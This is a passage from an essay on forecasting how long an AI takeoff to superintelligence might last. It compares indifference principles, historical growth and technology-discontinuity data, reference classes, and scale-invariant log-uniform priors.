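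Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, pointed out that the device can be applied equally well to quantities that lead to contradictory answers. His example was density and specific volume, which Keynes had used against the unrepaired principle. Takeoff has a similar pair in its duration, T months, and its average speed, 1/T, which is the fraction of the takeoff completed per month. The speed runs from 1/120 to 1, which makes 119 equal steps of 1/120. A takeoff of under a year has a speed above 10/120, and 110 of the steps are in that range. Each step is as indivisible as each month was, so a fast takeoff now gets a probability of 110/119, or about 92%.

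Keynes held that the device could not be used for density and volume, because there are no definite units for judging which ranges are equal. Ramsey is still right that the stated conditions do not rule the case out. Excluding it depends on a further judgment about which quantities have proper units. Someone could argue that months are proper units and steps of speed are not, but that would be a new premise about measurement, which the principle of indifference does not provide.

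Ramsey's version of the principle uses an idea from the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson. A determinable is a general respect in which things can vary, such as colour, and an absolute determinate is a fully specific value of it, such as one exact shade. Ramsey held that if we are certain that a thing has one of a finite number of absolute determinates under the same determinable, and our evidence is symmetrical between them, then they are equally probable. This covers dice, coins and cards, but not the position of a point on a line, which has infinitely many exact values. Ramsey thought that no principle for such cases could avoid contradictions, so he concluded that in them "there is no probability".

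Every list in the table fails on this version, because duration is a determinable and "fast" is a range of durations, not an exact one. Rounding T to whole days would make the list finite, but a takeoff of 212 days could still have lasted a few hours more or less. Rounding the speed instead would bring back the contradiction. Ramsey's rule is safer than Keynes's because it gives a forecaster no prior for T.

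### Counting the possibilities instead

Michael Duncan, in *On the Principle of Indifference*, accepts Keynes's treatment of the book. A card drawn from a full deck is either a spade or not, but "not a spade" divides into hearts, clubs and diamonds, so the probability of a spade is 1/4. Duncan disagrees with Keynes about equal evidence. He thinks Keynes's definition of irrelevance does make the principle circular, and proposes to measure evidence by the number of possible states of affairs in which each alternative is true. In the deck, 13 cards would make "spade" true and 39 would make it false, and we can count them without mentioning probability.

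For takeoff, this would mean listing every way it might unfold, at the same level of detail. The probability of a fast takeoff would be the share of the list that finished within a year. Duncan's coin-tossing machine allows such a count because he stipulates ten launch velocities, and physics determines how the coin lands at each. Nobody has a comparable list for AI research, and any course of events we wrote down could be divided further, according to when an experiment finished or how long a shipment of chips was delayed.

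Duncan accepts that the principle cannot be applied when a problem does not determine the equal possibilities, and he sees no reason why every question must have an answer. But he doubts that real cases are like this, because our words refer to definite things even when we do not know what they are. Someone who has never learned what "spades" means is still talking about 13 particular cards, and the probability of drawing one is still 1/4. Perhaps "fast takeoff" likewise refers to a definite share of the possible courses of events. But a forecaster who does not know that share cannot use it as a prior, just as someone who does not know what "spades" means cannot use the 1/4 to place a bet.

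## Looking for past transitions to learn from

Keynes's repaired rule forbids equal probabilities when we know something relevant about one alternative and nothing comparable about the others. We might find such knowledge in history. No AI takeoff has happened yet, but world economic growth has accelerated dramatically at least twice, and some technologies have suddenly advanced far beyond their earlier trends. If these events resemble takeoff, a forecaster who gives fast, moderate and slow takeoff one third each may be leaving out evidence.

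### Growth as a sequence of modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divided two million years of economic history into a few long periods, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. He used 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce. Direct estimates cover only the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred the earlier ones from population, reasoning that when people live near subsistence, extra output mainly leads to population growth. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson relied on only two population figures, about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

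Hanson fitted these data in two ways. One model simply adds several exponential curves together. The other blends an old mode of growth x with a new mode y by the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where a controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson's estimates were 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which grew up alongside farming.

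| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, blend |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | (none) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The last row assumes that the next speed-up will resemble an earlier one. In the blend, farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as foraging output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. For a third case, Hanson compared the foraging economy with the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared. Brain size doubled every 34 million years, and the foraging economy doubled about 150 times as fast. Dividing 6.3 years by each of these three factors gives the doubling times of one to two weeks.

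The method would have done reasonably well once before. Someone in 1600 who knew the doubling time of the farming economy and the size of the two earlier speed-ups could have predicted that the next economy would double every four to six years. By the late twentieth century, the world economy was doubling every 15 years or so. The prediction would have been too fast by a factor of three or four, but most people in 1600 would have thought even doubling every 15 years absurdly fast.

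Still, the apparent precision of the forecast comes from the choice of model. The simple sum fits the data almost as well as the blend (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%), but it allows a next doubling time of as much as four years, about 160 times the blend's shortest figure. The blend also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which no one had observed. Hanson explained the gap between 6.3 and 15 years by supposing that the transition to industry was still under way. His forecasts changed accordingly. In June 1998, announcing an early version in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the final version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote that the pattern "weakly" suggests a doubling time of days. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a speed-up of 60 to 250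 times and a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so his range again requires starting from about six years.

Three cases could not support so narrow a range even if the assumption behind it were right. Suppose the next speed-up factor comes from the same distribution as the earlier three. It is then equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four, so the chance that it falls between the smallest and largest of the earlier factors is only 1/2. Without the animal brains, which are not an economy, two earlier factors remain and the chance is 1/3. (This is itself an argument from indifference, applied to the order of the cases and not to their speeds.)

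It is also unclear whether history consists of modes at all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* compares Hanson's account with a picture of continuous acceleration, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* projects that the economy would reach infinite size this century if that pattern continued. Hanson's data fit such a curve much less well, with an average error of 10% and infinite output in 2004. Curves of this kind have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960, three researchers projected that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

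Archaeology does not obviously favor either growth modes or continuous acceleration. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson welcomed finds of unexpectedly early stone-tipped spears and settlements, because his model implies a smooth build-up to farming and no sudden revolution 50,000 years ago. But continuous acceleration also implies a smooth build-up, and Hanson admits that the data for these eras are poor. Cold Takes finds no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues more cautiously that, because growth has sped up greatly over history, even someone who trusts none of the models should give another great speed-up some probability.

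These doubling times measure growth after a transition, whereas T is the length of the transition itself. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that each transition took much less time than the old economy needed to double. Farming took a few millennia to arrive, when the doubling time was about 250,000 years, and industry took a few centuries, when it was about 900 years. If "a few" means three, farming arrived in about 1% of the old doubling time and industry in about 33%. The same fractions of today's 15-year doubling time are two months and five years. Two months would be a fast takeoff and five years a slow one, so the two precedents give no reason to prefer either. Hanson's own forecast is closer to five years, with the economy doubling annually within three years of a noticeable change and perhaps growing a million-fold in the next two.

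Hanson's next growth mode also matches T only loosely. He expects it to come from machines that merely equal human workers, most likely computer copies of human brains, because they would be so cheap to produce. The economy could therefore be doubling every month while AI far better than the best humans was still years away.

### Jumps in individual technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for precedents on a smaller scale. For *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), it collected inventions that might have caused abrupt progress, found a measure with historical data for each, and calculated how many years ahead of trend each advance came. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That would be 100 years' progress in five years, a discontinuity of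 95 years. The group called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

They examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed 2,085 years ahead. Only 14 of the 88 discontinuities were both large and robust, and ten events produced them. Grace (2020) adds five events that produced smaller robust jumps.

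Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition, which the researchers used to test the effect of AlexNet, a neural network that won a well-known competition in 2012. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to extrapolate from.

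It is tempting to read a base rate off these counts, but the study supports very different ones:

- 32% of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity.
- 1.4% of new data points, on average, were such discontinuities.
- Each trend had, on average, 0.001 of them a year, or about a 1% chance in ten years.

A forecaster has to decide whether takeoff corresponds to a whole trend, a single advance or a period of years. How often discontinuities occur also depends on the type of measure. Discontinuities of at least ten years appeared in 13 of the 16 trends for features of products, such as the size of ships, but in only 2 of the 6 trends for how well a product does its main job, and neither of those 2 had a large one. Whether a trend has a jump at all can depend on which curve we extrapolate. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's biggest ships shows eleven jumps if we expect linear or exponential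 progress, but none of as much as ten years if we extrapolate a hyperbola. Similarly, a six-month takeoff might be a huge discontinuity relative to today's trend, but no discontinuity if the trend was already accelerating.

The selection of cases makes all these rates too high. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and it offers the count only as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to reduce this bias by starting from a list of 50 technologies. It finds big discontinuities in 12 of them, assumes that a third of these would prove large and robust on closer study, and arrives at 4 in 50, or 8%, which it warns may still be too high. The one-third is a guess, and the 8% is the chance that a technology's history contains a jump somewhere, not the chance that any particular transition will be fast.

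### Which past cases count as similar

Choosing between these figures is an instance of the reference class problem. We can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification (Hájek, 2007). People usually raise this problem against the view that probabilities are frequencies. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it also affects versions of the other main views of probability, including Laplace's definition, under which a probability depends on how we divide the possible cases.

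Hájek separates the metaphysical problem of what an event's probability really is from the epistemological problem of which probability someone should act on. He dissolves the metaphysical problem by taking conditional probability as basic. Fast takeoff then has one probability given that takeoff is an economic transition and another given that it is an advance in one technology, and the two don't conflict. He concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

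Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, repeat a well-known example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians. (Strictly, these numbers prove that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers unless one person belonged to both groups, and only Alfred does. The example works as intended if eleven people paid.)

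A traditional answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable data. For takeoff, the narrowest class is past AI takeoffs, but there have been none, and each way of widening the class gives a different estimate. Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is less severe for someone who makes many predictions. If two models of hospital readmission disagree about a large group of patients, we can treat that group as a new class, count how many return, and learn that at least one of the models is wrong. A forecast of T concerns a single case, so we cannot do this before the event.

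A forecaster who can't choose among reference classes might weight them equally, but this applies the principle of indifference to classes instead of speeds, and the result still depends on how the options are listed. Suppose, crudely, that economic transitions give fast takeoff a probability of 1/2 (one of the two, scaled down, took under a year) and that technologies give it 8%. Equal weights produce 29%. If we instead count technologies as four classes, following the groups into which AI Impacts sorted its measures, and give each of them 8%, equal weights over the five classes produce 16%, although we have learned nothing new about takeoff. Keynes's example of the man from the British Isles has the same problem, with countries in place of classes. Reference classes raise a further problem because takeoff can belong to all of them at once, whereas the man lives in only one country. "The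 right class" may therefore not pick out one of a set of exclusive alternatives.

Unequal weights avoid the arbitrary count but need a justification. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected many reference classes for a different question, whether superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070, and obtained priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He set the weights partly by intuition. The method of averaging also made a large difference. For the share of species that die out when a much more intelligent species appears, an arithmetic mean gave 6.69% and a geometric mean 0.524%. Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach an extreme answer.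 That seems right, and it is a good reason to list the classes even if one doubts any average of them.

### Whether precedent applies when the researcher improves

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they predict from how the case at hand works. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 over which view suits takeoff, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

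Hanson began with tools that help to improve other tools. Sets of tools often go through a burst of mutual improvement, but it usually runs out. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding within a few years and never became radically productive. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

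Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the people improving them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that farming, science and computers all made humanity more productive, but nobody could reinvest the gains in a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, as an AI could. Past growth therefore shows how progress unfolds when the researchers' minds stay the same. Suppose chip speeds double with every two years of research. If the researchers are programs running on those chips, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. A forecaster who extrapolated the old two-year doubling time would be wrong even though the relation between research and progress had not changed.

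Engelbart is in any case a weaker precedent for T than Hanson needed in 2008. T begins when AI can do all of AI research. A company with such an AI could run many copies of it, which might supply the thousands of small insights that a small team could not.

Hanson objected more broadly that it is far too easy to invent theories of how the future will differ from the past. He argued that we should test such theories on familiar cases, where facts can refute them, before we trust them on remote ones. Without such a rule, forecasters could dismiss every precedent for a slow or a fast takeoff by describing a new mechanism. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for close repetitions of past events. Where the causes differ, he thought past events could still support loose, qualitative conclusions, but not exact figures.

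Although he rejected Hanson's reference class, he also argued from a precedent of his own, the evolution of human intelligence, in which evolution did not need longer and longer periods to produce further large gains. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* objects that evolution does not seem to have been optimising for the things humans excel at. AI developers are already trying hard to improve what they care about, so they may have fewer easy gains left.

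Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect a fast takeoff, on the grounds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He means claims with a low prior probability, so we cannot use this principle to set the prior. His evidence from familiar cases is more useful. Between 1971 and 2014, for instance, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because companies put vastly more labour and money into research. This is the kind of tested regularity that Hanson asks for, and it is evidence against a fast takeoff. But it concerns how much progress a given amount of research yields, and automated researchers could enormously increase the amount of research, so a fast takeoff remains possible.

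Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of extrapolation with the first nuclear reactor, although he says he isn't drawing an analogy with AI. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi had an assistant draw a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in steps of six inches. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone extrapolating from those steps would have expected it to level off again. Fermi announced that it would not do so after the next twelve inches, because he knew that each neutron would then produce more than one successor, 1.0006 on average. The count went on doubling every two minutes until he shut the reaction down.

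The Fermi example supports Yudkowsky's claim that a process can depart from its past behavior for reasons we can understand in advance. But Fermi could ignore the past record because physicists had already tested their theory of neutrons. Hanson demands the same kind of tested theory, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands the improvement of minds nearly as well. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to measure its effect. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is an early measurement of this effect, though people still did part of the research there.

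## Choosing a scale and a range for speed

Past transitions do not narrow T down much, so a forecaster might return to the principle of indifference. However, spreading probability evenly over durations from 1 to 120 months does not spread it evenly over speeds, as Ramsey's objection showed. Keynes had discussed the same difficulty with a pair of physical quantities.

### Volume, density and a random chord

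Suppose we know that the specific volume of a substance (the volume of a fixed mass of it, compared with water) lies between 1 and 3, and nothing else. By the principle of indifference, the volume is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. But we could also describe the substance by its density, which is 1 divided by the specific volume and so lies between 1/3 and 1. A volume below 2 is a density above 1/2, which covers three quarters of that range. Applying the principle to density therefore gives a volume below 2 a probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2.

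Keynes, who took the example from von Kries, blamed the way we measure such qualities. We can rank substances from the densest to the lightest, but he thought the ranking need not tell us whether one gap is twice as large as another. The numbers come from a convention, and volume and density are two conventions for the same ranking. Nitsche, a critic of von Kries, had proposed counting the smallest differences we can physically detect, but Keynes suspected that this was only a third convention.

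His diagnosis does not fit takeoff very well. Ten years is ten times as long as one year regardless of convention, yet uniform priors over T and 1/T conflict in exactly the same way as uniform priors over volume and density. Proper units therefore do not settle which intervals should get equal probability.

In a more famous case, from geometry, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked in 1889 how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. If we fix one end of the chord and choose its direction at random, the answer is 1/3. If we fix the direction and slide the chord across the circle at random, it is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. Keynes thought that these were answers to different questions. He treated a chord as an extremely thin area, a triangle in the first solution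 and a parallel-sided strip in the second, and held that we must choose the shape before we shrink the area to a line.

Sometimes the choice of scale makes almost no difference. Henri Poincaré showed that if a wheel has many narrow compartments, alternately black and white, then any reasonably smooth distribution of stopping points makes black and white about equally likely. Similarly, any smooth prior over T gives a probability of about 1/2 that T, rounded to whole days, is even. The probability that takeoff is fast does depend on the scale, because "fast" is one unbroken stretch of the range.

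### Three priors for T

A fast takeoff had a probability of about 9% when we counted equal steps of duration and about 92% when we counted equal steps of speed. If we treat T as continuous, uniform priors over T and over 1/T give the same two figures.

A third option is to treat equal ratios alike, so that a takeoff of 1 to 2 months is as likely as one of 10 to 20 months or one of 50 to 100. This is the log-uniform prior, and with it the probability is

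log 12 ÷ log 120 = 52%

| | Uniform in duration | Log-uniform | Uniform in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (up to 1 year) | 9% | 52% | 92% |
| Moderate (1 to 3 years) | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| Slow (3 to 10 years) | 71% | 25% | 2% |
| Median T | 5 years | 11 months | 2 months |

Both uniform priors are rather extreme. A uniform prior over duration makes a takeoff as likely to end in the last month of the tenth year as in the second month, while a uniform prior over speed gives even odds that it will end within two months. Looking like a sensible compromise is not an argument for the log-uniform prior, since many other priors also give probabilities between 9% and 92%.

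### Deriving the log-uniform prior

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) started from the premise that we should assign the same probabilities in two problems if we have the same information in both. He then imagined two observers timing the same physical process with watches that run at different rates. If neither knows anything about the time scale of the process, they are in the same state of knowledge, so they should adopt the same prior even though they record different numbers.

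For takeoff, suppose that one forecaster measures T in months and a second uses a unit q times shorter, so that the second forecaster's number is qT. Let f(T) be the first forecaster's probability density, which is the probability per month in the neighbourhood of T, and let g be the second forecaster's density in the shorter unit. They are describing the same event, so the probabilities must match:

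f(T) = q × g(qT)

If both are equally ignorant of the scale, f and g are the same function, and therefore

f(T) = q × f(qT)

Setting T = 1 gives f(q) = f(1) ÷ q. Since q could be any positive number, the density at any duration must be a constant divided by that duration:

f(T) = c ÷ T

Adding up this density between two durations a and b gives c × log(b/a), which depends only on their ratio. For a range from 1 to 120 months, c is 1 ÷ log 120, so the chance of a takeoff within a year is 52%, as shown in the table.

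The logarithm of 1/T is the negative of the logarithm of T, so a prior that is log-uniform for duration is also log-uniform for speed. The conflict between volume and density disappears for the same reason. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Keynes's range for volume is the square root of 3, about 1.73, and a substance with that volume also has the midpoint density.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already recommended this prior for positive quantities, because it treats a quantity and any power of it alike. Jaynes thought this reason was a step in the right direction but not sufficient. No prior keeps its form under every change of variable, so we have to know which changes leave our problem the same. He also showed that the prior suits a positive quantity only if we do not know its scale.

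Jaynes's argument depends more on that assumption than on the change of units. A forecaster with a uniform prior over 1 to 120 months can convert it into a uniform prior over about 4 to 522 weeks, and a fast takeoff still has a probability of 9%. Jaynes makes the stronger requirement that a takeoff of 1 to 2 months be as likely as one of 1 to 2 weeks, provided both lie within the range of our ignorance. Someone who rejects this is expressing an opinion about how long takeoffs last, not making a mistake about units.

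Jaynes described his method as indifference between problems rather than between events. He thought that intuitions about which events are equally likely are often wrong, but that a careful statement of a problem determines which other problems are equivalent to it.

### Why the range matters

The log-uniform prior needs a minimum and a maximum. It gives the interval from 1 to 10 months the same weight as the interval from 10 to 100 months, and the same again to every further factor of ten in either direction. There are infinitely many such intervals, so without end points their weights add up to infinity, and no choice of the constant c can make them add up to 1.

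Nor can we solve this by letting the range grow without limit, because the answer depends on how we approach the limit, as with Keynes's thin areas. The probability of a fast takeoff approaches 1 if the minimum shrinks towards zero while the maximum stays fixed, and 0 if the maximum grows while the minimum stays fixed. If we multiply the maximum and divide the minimum by the same growing factor, the probability approaches 1/2. If we divide the minimum by that factor twice, it approaches 2/3.

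Jaynes accepted that our ignorance of scale has limits. No earthly problem stays equivalent when a length in it changes from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy. He held that the prior still has the right form within the range where we are ignorant. *Ignorance pdfs*, a set of notes on such priors, likewise sets the probability to zero outside an allowed range. We have to get that range from background information.

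For T, the table shows how the probability of a takeoff within a year changes with the end points.

| Range of T | Uniform in duration | Log-uniform | Uniform in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month to 10 years | 9% | 52% | 92% |
| 1 hour to 10 years | 10% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 1 month to 100 years | 1% | 35% | 92% |
| 1 hour to 100 years | 1% | 66% | over 99.9% |

The minimum duration has little effect on the uniform prior over duration, and the maximum has little effect on the uniform prior over speed, but both affect the log-uniform prior. With a range from one hour to ten years, the log-uniform prior gives 58% to takeoffs that last less than a month, because a month is about 730 times as long as an hour, while ten years is only 120 times as long as a month. Few people who set the minimum at an hour just to be safe would accept that probability.

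A forecaster can avoid this result by assigning probabilities to the added stretches separately. Suppose they give 5% to takeoffs of less than a month, 5% to takeoffs of more than ten years, and spread the remaining 90% log-uniformly between. The probability of a fast takeoff is then 5% + 0.9 × 52%, which is still about 52%. This is a more reasonable way to allow for surprises than moving the end points, but the two 5% figures are judgments about how long takeoffs last and don't follow from scale invariance. If the forecaster keeps 5% below a month but puts 25% above ten years, the probability of a fast takeoff falls to 41%.

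### Whether takeoff has a scale of its own

Jaynes gave a test for ignorance of scale. If changing the scale makes the problem look different to us in any way, we already knew something about the scale.

To apply Jaynes's test, suppose a forecaster is told that T lies between 1 and 120 units, but not what the unit is, and is asked for the chance that T is at most 12. Perhaps 52% is a fair answer. If the unit is an hour, the forecaster will want to lower that figure, because a large training run takes weeks or months and hardly any of the work AI developers now do to produce a better model fits into half a day. If the unit is a century, the forecaster will want to raise it, because it is hard to see what would occupy automated researchers for more than 1,200 years. The problem looks different when the scale changes, so by Jaynes's test the forecaster isn't ignorant of the scale.

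With months as the unit, these two pressures are weaker and work against each other, so the log-uniform prior may be a fair approximation. But several known time scales fall inside the range or close to it. A batch of advanced chips takes months to make, and a chip factory takes years to build. Human research projects often take months or years, though this matters less once AI does the research.

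Such facts can change the prior a good deal. If every route to superintelligence included at least one three-month training run, the minimum would rise to three months, and the log-uniform probability of a fast takeoff would fall from 52% to 38%. That premise is doubtful, because automated researchers might shorten training or get much more out of an existing model. They would have more trouble speeding up the construction of a factory, but takeoff may not need new factories. A defender of the log-uniform prior could reasonably say that we know several time scales, spread from weeks to years, but not which will limit the speed of takeoff. That is a better defence than ignorance of scale, but it relies on knowledge of how AI research works.

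The test is also in some tension with the end points, because any facts that would justify a minimum of one month or a maximum of ten years are facts about the scale of takeoff. Stronger evidence for the range therefore weakens a forecaster's claim to be ignorant within it, unless that evidence bears only on the extremes.

Jaynes had a second way of using his result. He treated the log-uniform form as a starting measure and not yet as anyone's opinion, and then used maximum entropy to take account of whatever we know. Maximum entropy alone depends on how we divide the possibilities, and for a continuous quantity he removed this dependence by comparing the prior p with a measure m:

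H = −∫ p(T) log(p(T) ÷ m(T)) dT

Scale invariance gives m(T) = 1/T. Suppose a forecaster has good grounds for a 70% chance that takeoff will last more than a year. The rule then spreads 30% log-uniformly over the first year and 70% log-uniformly over the other nine, so the probability of a takeoff within three years is 63%. If m were uniform in duration, the same information would give a probability of 46%. The choice of scale therefore still matters after the forecaster has some evidence, although less than before.

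John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any prior should be called an "ignorance prior". Probabilities over a partition must add up to 1, so we can't express ignorance by giving every alternative a low value. The log-uniform prior illustrates his worry because it gives a 75% probability to a takeoff within three years, which many forecasters would consider a definite and rather bold opinion.

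### Jaynes's method applied to the chord

Jaynes believed that his method also solved Bertrand's problem. Bertrand did not specify the orientation, size or position of the circle, so Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer must not depend on any of them. From these three symmetries he derived a probability of 1/2. He then threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the chords they made followed the distribution he had predicted.

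Drory (2015) argues in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that the same three symmetries also support the other two answers. When a straw lands across two overlapping circles, it makes one line but two chords with different midpoints. Requiring that the circle's position not matter then leads to 1/2. If we instead throw a dart with a straw attached, we can turn the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of its chord. A dart that lands inside two overlapping circles then gives one midpoint but two different lines. The same requirement now takes a different mathematical form and leads to 1/4. If we spin a needle to pick a point on the rim and spin it again to pick a direction, we get 1/3.

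Drory also did an experiment, balancing a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and letting it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and in 123 of these (34%) the chord was longer than the side of the triangle. His experiment confirms 1/3 just as well as Jaynes's confirmed 1/2. Jaynes had tested only a calculation about thrown straws. Drory concludes that the method is useful once we know how the chord is chosen, but cannot tell us how to choose it.

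Something similar happens with takeoff if we ask from which moment the forecaster is ignorant of the scale. Suppose that an earlier milestone, such as the full automation of coding, comes exactly 12 months before the start of T. The time from that milestone to superintelligence is T + 12, which lies between 13 and 132 months. A forecaster who applies scale invariance to this longer period gives a fast takeoff a probability of

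log(24/13) ÷ log(132/13) = 26%

which is half the earlier figure. Jaynes could answer that anyone who knows about the 12 months knows something about scale, so the symmetry does not hold for the longer period. That seems right. But T starts at the milestone it does because that was a convenient definition, and nothing in the definition makes us more ignorant of the time after it than of the time after some other milestone.

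Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, defend indifference by applying it to the ways of choosing a chord rather than to the chords themselves. They average over every possible way of tossing a stick onto the circle. They insist that we first specify what we are tossing, because a stick and a pair of pebbles may give different answers. For takeoff, we would average over all the ways of distributing probability over T. If we divide the range into equal months and treat them alike, each month gets the same average probability and the result is again 9%, while equal steps of speed again give 92%. Averaging therefore doesn't help a forecaster who hasn't yet decided whether to divide time or speed into equal steps.

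### Indifference over the quantity that explains

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a way to choose between scales in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). He considers Sue, who has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours. A uniform prior over duration gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took no more than an hour and a half. But Sue's average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and the trip took at most an hour and a half if her speed was at least 66.7, so a uniform prior over speed gives a probability of 2/3.

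Huemer chooses 2/3 because, with the distance fixed, Sue's speed explains how long she took, not the reverse. His general rule, the Explanatory Priority Proviso, is to apply the principle of indifference at the most basic level of explanation. On this view, causes are more basic than their effects, earlier states than later ones, and the parts of a thing than the whole.

The rule gives plausible results in simpler cases. Suppose someone draws a red, blue or green marble, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. We could assign a probability of 1/2 each to "on" and "off", or 1/3 to each colour. Most people will agree with Huemer that the lamp has a 1/3 chance of being on, because the marble's colour determines the state of the lamp.

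Takeoff seems at first to resemble Sue's trip, because the two milestones are fixed and the pace of progress between them determines how long takeoff lasts. If the resemblance holds, then by Huemer's rule we should be indifferent over speed, and a fast takeoff would have a probability of 92%.

Huemer means priority in the world, not in our definitions. Two people who learn the concepts of speed and duration in opposite orders should not therefore assign different probabilities about Sue. This is his answer to the objection that the average speed of a takeoff is just 1/T, a number we calculate from the duration.

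A harder problem is that we can express the same pace in two ways. Sue drove at between 50 and 100 miles per hour, or between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes per mile. How hard she pressed the accelerator explains both figures equally well. If we spread probability evenly over minutes per mile, the chance that she took no more than an hour and a half goes back to 1/2. We can use Huemer's rule to choose pace as the variable, but not to choose between these two measures of it, which is Keynes's problem of volume and density again. Huemer allows that where neither description is more basic, the probability may be indeterminate or we may need a further principle.

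The order of explanation can also vary from case to case. If Sue had to arrive at a fixed time, she would have chosen her speed to get there on time, so the duration of the trip would explain the speed. Likewise, if governments agreed to stretch takeoff over at least five years, the agreed duration would explain the speed of takeoff. A forecaster who doesn't know whether there will be such an agreement doesn't know which quantity explains the other.

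Huemer discusses this sort of ignorance. A chemist who knew only about atoms would apply indifference to arrangements of atoms, and would have to start again after learning that atoms have parts. Huemer suggests applying indifference at the most basic level we know of and, if we discover a deeper one, revising our probabilities by some means other than Bayes' rule. When there is dispute over which level is most basic, he recommends asking a more abstract question, such as what the basic constituents of matter are, and applying indifference to the possible answers.

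Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, argues that moving up brings back the old difficulty. Huemer wants to show that a long run of one outcome is evidence that it will continue, without assuming that its chance stays the same over time. So he divides the possible laws into those with a stable chance and all the others. Smithson points out that a sceptic can divide them differently, listing separately a law on which the chance is stable up to now and zero afterwards. The argument for expecting the run to continue then fails. A forecaster could likewise divide the possible courses of takeoff into "steady pace" and "anything else", or could list separately a pace that holds until chips run out and then collapses. Smithson also finds it unclear how the proviso applies to a standard puzzle about a factory that makes cubes of unknown size, where indifference could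 be applied to either the length of a side or the area of a face.

Even so, Huemer's rule gives a good reason not to stop at 1/T. The average speed of Sue's trip depends on her speed at each moment, which in turn depends on the road and the engine. The average speed of a takeoff is no more basic. It depends on the pace at each moment, which depends on things like how much research the AI systems can do, how long their experiments take, and how much each software improvement helps with the next. On Huemer's view, if we should apply indifference anywhere in the problem, we should apply it to these causes.

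## Spreading ignorance over the causes of speed

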